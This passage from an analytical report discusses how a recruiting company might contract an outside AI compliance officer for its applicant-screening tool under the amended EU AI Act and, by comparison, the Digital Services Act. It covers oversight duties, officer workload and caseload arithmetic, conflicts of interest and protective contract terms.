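Article 4 already requires every deployer, whatever kind of AI it uses, to support the AI literacy of its staff and of anyone else who operates AI on its behalf, such as an agency that screens applicants with the company's tool. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, eased this duty. A company must now take measures to support literacy, but it doesn't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. According to *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, a company can meet the duty without an AI officer and may use outside trainers. The regulator recommends keeping a record of the training.

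The heavier duties apply only to high-risk systems, which include tools that rank job applicants. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* explains that such a tool remains high-risk under the draft guidelines even if a personnel manager approves the final hire. The duties can also apply to employers outside the EU if people in the EU use the AI's output, so a British company that used the tool to fill jobs in Dublin might have to comply.

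The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the full text of these duties. An outside officer could help with most of them:

| Duty | What an outside officer can do | What the company still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Assign competent people to oversee the tool | Train the reviewers and test whether they really review | Give the reviewers time, and authority to overrule the tool |
| Monitor the tool | Read a sample of decisions and compare the tool's use with the supplier's instructions | Report serious incidents immediately and suspend a tool that may be dangerous |
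| Use relevant and representative input data | Check the data for gaps | Correct the data it controls |
| Keep logs for at least six months | Check that the logs are complete | Store the logs it controls |
| Tell applicants about the tool | Check the wording | Send the notice |

Human oversight is the hardest of these to hand over. Article 26 requires the people who do it to have "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as support. It doesn't require them to be employees, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so the company could probably hire outside reviewers. But reading 9,900 rejected applications carefully, at five minutes each, would take 825 hours, more than half of a full-time officer's year. If the reviewers came from the officer's firm, the officer would also have to check colleagues' work. It makes more sense for the company's own staff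 to review applications and the officer to check how well they do it.

The reviewers' authority has to come from the company in any case. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies tend to assume an organisational chart satisfies the oversight duty. Adding an outside officer's name to the chart wouldn't help much. Better evidence would be a written rule that a reviewer may move an applicant from red to green without asking the head of personnel, and a log of how often reviewers have done so. The 2026 amendments require the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, which may clarify how far a deployer can rely on outsiders.

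### When the duties begin

The literacy duty has applied since 2 February 2025. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*, written before the amendments, gives 3 August 2026 as the date national authorities start enforcing it.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the amendments postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for AI used in employment, education and credit assessment, as National Law Review reports. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. An officer hired by the recruiting company today would have about a year to prepare before Article 26 could apply to the hiring tool.

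It might not apply even then, because a high-risk system already on the market before the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the first unit of that type and model went on the market, so an employer that buys a tool in 2028 could still benefit if the supplier first sold it in 2026 and hasn't redesigned it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they change.

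This exemption gives the officer another reason to follow the supplier's updates, because a significant redesign would bring the tool under the Act, perhaps without anyone in the personnel department realising it. The GDPR applies whether or not the tool is exempt, so the company still can't reject applicants automatically without safeguards.

### The compliance officer that online platforms must have

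Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, does require online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to have a compliance function that is independent of their operations. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces the requirement, Article 41. The head of the function reports directly to the platform's management body and can warn it about risks or breaches of the law. The platform must also give regulators the head's name and contact details.

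Platforms probably can't outsource the job of head of compliance. The European Commission's *COM Proposal 2020-12-15* (2020) included a sentence letting compliance officers work as staff or on contract, much like DPOs, but the final law omits it. The law requires the head to be an "independent senior manager", and a consultant who visits twice a month is unlikely to fit that description. *DSA Recital 99*, in the law's preamble, refers to monitoring compliance "within the organisation", and the European Commission calls the post part of an "internal compliance function".

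It is less clear whether the other compliance officers can be contractors. Article 41 doesn't forbid a platform from using contractors for that work under an internal head. The missing sentence suggests that legislators turned against contracting, but they may have dropped it only because they replaced the proposal's individual officers with a compliance function.

The law also requires a yearly independent audit, which the compliance officers organise and supervise. Platforms therefore have both an inside officer, who can learn about decisions early, and an outside auditor. The Gujarat experiment seemed to support a similar division between a company's own adviser and an assigned inspector, but here no regulator assigns the auditor.

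The platform can't remove the head without the management body's prior approval, and this rule is worth copying in an AI officer's contract. It is weaker than a DPO's protection in one respect, because the management body could approve a removal that punishes honest advice. But it covers removal for any reason, so a department head who dislikes the officer can't remove them alone on a pretext.

Under the amended AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office, rather than the company, may appoint independent experts and auditors to help monitor the systems the Office supervises. The Office can also recover the cost of its work from a company it finds in breach. The recruiting company's officer can't expect much help from this, because the Office mainly supervises providers that build systems on their own general-purpose models. An ordinary employer that uses a hiring tool remains under national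 supervision.

### A service on sale

The DPO Centre offers an officer who maps where a client uses AI, writes its AI policies, manages risks such as bias, prepares it for the AI Act, and advises on AI strategy. The company's sales page shows what a client can buy, but not how well the service works. It doesn't include the number of clients each officer has, so a buyer would need to ask.

Making the same officer responsible for strategy and oversight could create a conflict of interest at the recruiting company. If the officer recommends the hiring tool in spring to save money, and finds in autumn that it rejects good applicants, they have to criticise their own recommendation in their report. The company could avoid this by leaving strategy out of the contract.

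The DPO Centre recognises a different conflict, between the roles of AI lead and DPO. It says the two "should not sit with the same person" because they need different expertise, yet it offers to supply both. It also says that separate staff deliver the two services and that clients can buy either one alone.

Appointing different people as AI officer and DPO avoids some conflicts of interest. Suppose the AI officer wants to keep rejected applications for two years to test the tool for bias, and the DPO has to decide whether the law allows it. One person holding both posts would be judging their own plan, the kind of conflict the X-FAB judgment describes. Two people can disagree, and each is more likely to have the right expertise.

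But they would still have the same employer. If the DPO tells the board that the AI officer's plan is unlawful, she is criticising a colleague in front of a client. If the AI officer reports that the DPO approved a poor impact assessment, the client may blame the firm and cancel both contracts. Any unwelcome finding by either officer therefore puts more of the firm's money at risk. This is a good reason to hire the two officers from different firms, although the conflict is less serious than in the Berlin case, in which the DPO ran the companies he monitored.

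Using one firm makes it easier for the two officers to coordinate, an advantage The DPO Centre naturally emphasises. If one officer learns that the hiring tool has begun to collect video, they can tell the other. Two firms could get much of the same benefit from a monthly joint call, though this would take some extra hours.

### How many clients one officer can serve

Suppose the recruiting company's officer works full-time and has 1,500 hours a year for clients, after holidays, training and administration. With 30 clients, each would get 50 hours. To see whether 50 hours is enough, assume that the company now screens applicants all year round and needs the following work:

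| Task | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Reading screening decisions | 100 a month, six minutes each | 120 |
| Reporting to the board | Four reports, eight hours each | 32 |
| Checking system changes | Six changes, ten hours each | 60 |
| Incidents and training | A fixed allowance | 28 |
| Total | | 240 |

At 240 hours per client, the officer could serve six clients and have 60 hours left over. Each client would need 30 working days a year, or two and a half a month. The DPO Centre's smallest arrangement, one day a month, would cover 40% of that.

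Reading decisions takes half of the officer's time, so it is an obvious place to save hours. Suppose a faulty update from the supplier leaves 3% of the tool's decisions clearly mistaken. A random sample of 100 decisions has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. An officer with only 50 hours would have 18 left after writing the four board reports, enough to read 15 decisions a month and do nothing else. The chance of finding a mistake in the sample in a given month would fall to about 37%.

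Ten hours for a system change may not be generous, because a proper check has several steps. The officer could run a few hundred old applications through both versions of the tool and see which ones change colour. They would then have to read the applications that moved from green to red, ask the supplier what had changed and write up the result.

The answer depends heavily on these rough assumptions. The officer could serve eight clients if reading a decision took three minutes, but could serve only four if it took ten. A client with several AI tools would need more hours. An AI model could read every application and flag suspicious rejections for the officer to concentrate on. But the model might share the hiring tool's blind spots, particularly if both use the same underlying technology, so the officer should still read a random sample without seeing the flags.

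Timing also matters. The recruiting company originally hired once a year. If all six clients screened applicants in the same two months and the officer read their full yearly samples then, the reading would take 720 hours, but the officer has only about 250 hours in two months. The officer would need clients that recruit at different times of year, or colleagues to help during the busy season.

Having fewer clients also makes the officer more dependent on each one. The following figures assume that all clients pay the same, and that together they pay only the €80,000 that a full-time specialist costs:

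| | 30 clients | Six clients |
|---|---|---|
| Hours available for each client | 50 | 250 |
| Yearly fee | €2,667 | €13,333 |
| Each client's share of income | 3% | 17% |
| Income lost if one client leaves | About 12 days' worth | Two months' worth |

An officer with six clients can find out much more about the hiring tool than one with 30, but risks losing two months' income by telling the board that the tool is unfair. The officer with 30 would lose much less income if one client left, but will rarely have read enough to make that criticism.

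A larger firm can ease this trade-off. Five officers who share 30 clients could give each client 250 hours, while each client would provide only 3% of the firm's income. But each officer would still do a sixth of their work for one client, and might worry about losing their job or bonus if that client left.

Six clients still seems the better choice. An officer with 50 hours per client will almost certainly miss things, but one who depends on six clients might still be honest, and a good contract can make honesty less risky.

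### What the contract should contain

The contract should guarantee at least 240 hours a year from a named officer, to stop the firm from assigning the same officer to 30 clients. The firm should also record its hours, because under a fixed fee it earns more per hour the fewer it works.

The guarantee also needs a reserve for bad months. Suppose four of the 100 decisions in one month's sample are wrong. The true error rate could be from about 1% to 10%, so the officer would want to read perhaps 300 more. That would take 30 hours, which is more than the allowance for a year's incidents and training. The officer should be able to use extra hours without asking the department under investigation. A yearly cap on those hours would limit the temptation to look for problems just to earn the extra fee.

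The officer also needs direct access to the tool's logs. Otherwise the personnel department could choose which files the officer sees, as some US investment advisers could with their outsourced compliance officers. Article 26 doesn't fully solve this, because it requires a deployer to keep only the logs under its control, and a supplier that hosts the tool may hold most of the logs. The 2026 amendments give a company that takes over as a system's provider a right to technical access, including for testing, but they don't give an ordinary deployer that right.

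The recruiting company therefore has to write the officer's access into its contract with the supplier. The contract should require the supplier to answer the officer's questions and, as far as data protection law allows, keep logs for longer than six months. Otherwise, an officer doing a yearly review in December might be unable to check a rejection from March.

Testing for bias raises another difficulty. The amended Act lets deployers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, to detect bias when this is strictly necessary. But a deployer may not let "other parties" access the data, and it is unclear whether an outside officer counts as one. An employee could run the test and give the officer only the totals, but the officer would then have to trust the employee. It would be better to start by submitting pairs of invented applications that differ only in the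 applicant's name, because this uses no real person's data and the Act allows sensitive data only where alternatives such as synthetic data wouldn't work.

If the company tells the officer about changes before making them, the officer won't first learn of a new cut-off score from a rejected applicant. Ten working days' notice would be reasonable for planned changes, and the company could tell the officer about an urgent repair on the same day. The company's contract with the supplier should require similar notice of updates, so that the company knows about them in time to tell the officer.

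Some changes can also give the company a provider's legal duties, which are heavier than a deployer's. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) lists ways this can happen, including building its own AI agent to sift CVs and putting its own brand on another provider's high-risk system. A manager could do either in good faith without knowing the legal result. Each change beyond six a year should add ten hours to the minimum, or the extra checks will use up the time for reading decisions.

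The officer should send all four reports straight to the board, with a copy to the head of personnel, who then can't soften criticism of her own department before the directors read it. The officer should also be able to call a director between reports, because a serious fault found in January shouldn't have to wait until the end of March.

When the board rejects a recommendation, it should give written reasons within, say, 30 days. Without this rule, directors could ignore the same finding in report after report. The company's lawyers may object that a written refusal could become evidence in a discrimination case. That risk is real, but an unanswered warning could look just as bad to a judge. A director who has to sign a refusal is also more likely to read the recommendation.

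A harder problem is that managers may ask the officer to raise awkward matters only by phone. The officer could deal with this by listing all important spoken advice in the next report. This would probably make some managers less open, so the officer should tell them about the practice from the start.

A ban on selling remedial work prevents the officer's firm from exaggerating a fault to get paid for repairing it, and from judging its own repair later. The ban should cover the whole firm and last for a year after the contract ends, since the firm could otherwise postpone the sale until then. Training is a borderline case, because an officer may recommend more of it and then be paid to provide it. The example avoids most of this problem by including training in the fixed fee.

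Finally, the company should be able to end the contract early only for stated causes, which prevents it from dismissing the officer over a critical report. The causes could include failure to deliver the agreed hours, incompetence, an undisclosed conflict of interest and the company's decision to stop using AI for hiring. The board itself should decide whether to end the contract and give its reasons in writing. If the company ends the contract without a valid cause, it should pay the remaining fees, which in the example would be about €26,667 with two years left. A determined company could easily afford that, but its directors would at least have to approve the payment.

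The company could still let the contract expire. With a three-year term instead of a one-year term, the officer would at least face renewal less often.

Strong protection could also keep a lazy officer in the job, so someone outside the officer's firm should reread a sample of the files once a year. If the second reader finds many mistakes that the officer missed, the board has evidence of incompetence and can end the contract for a stated cause.
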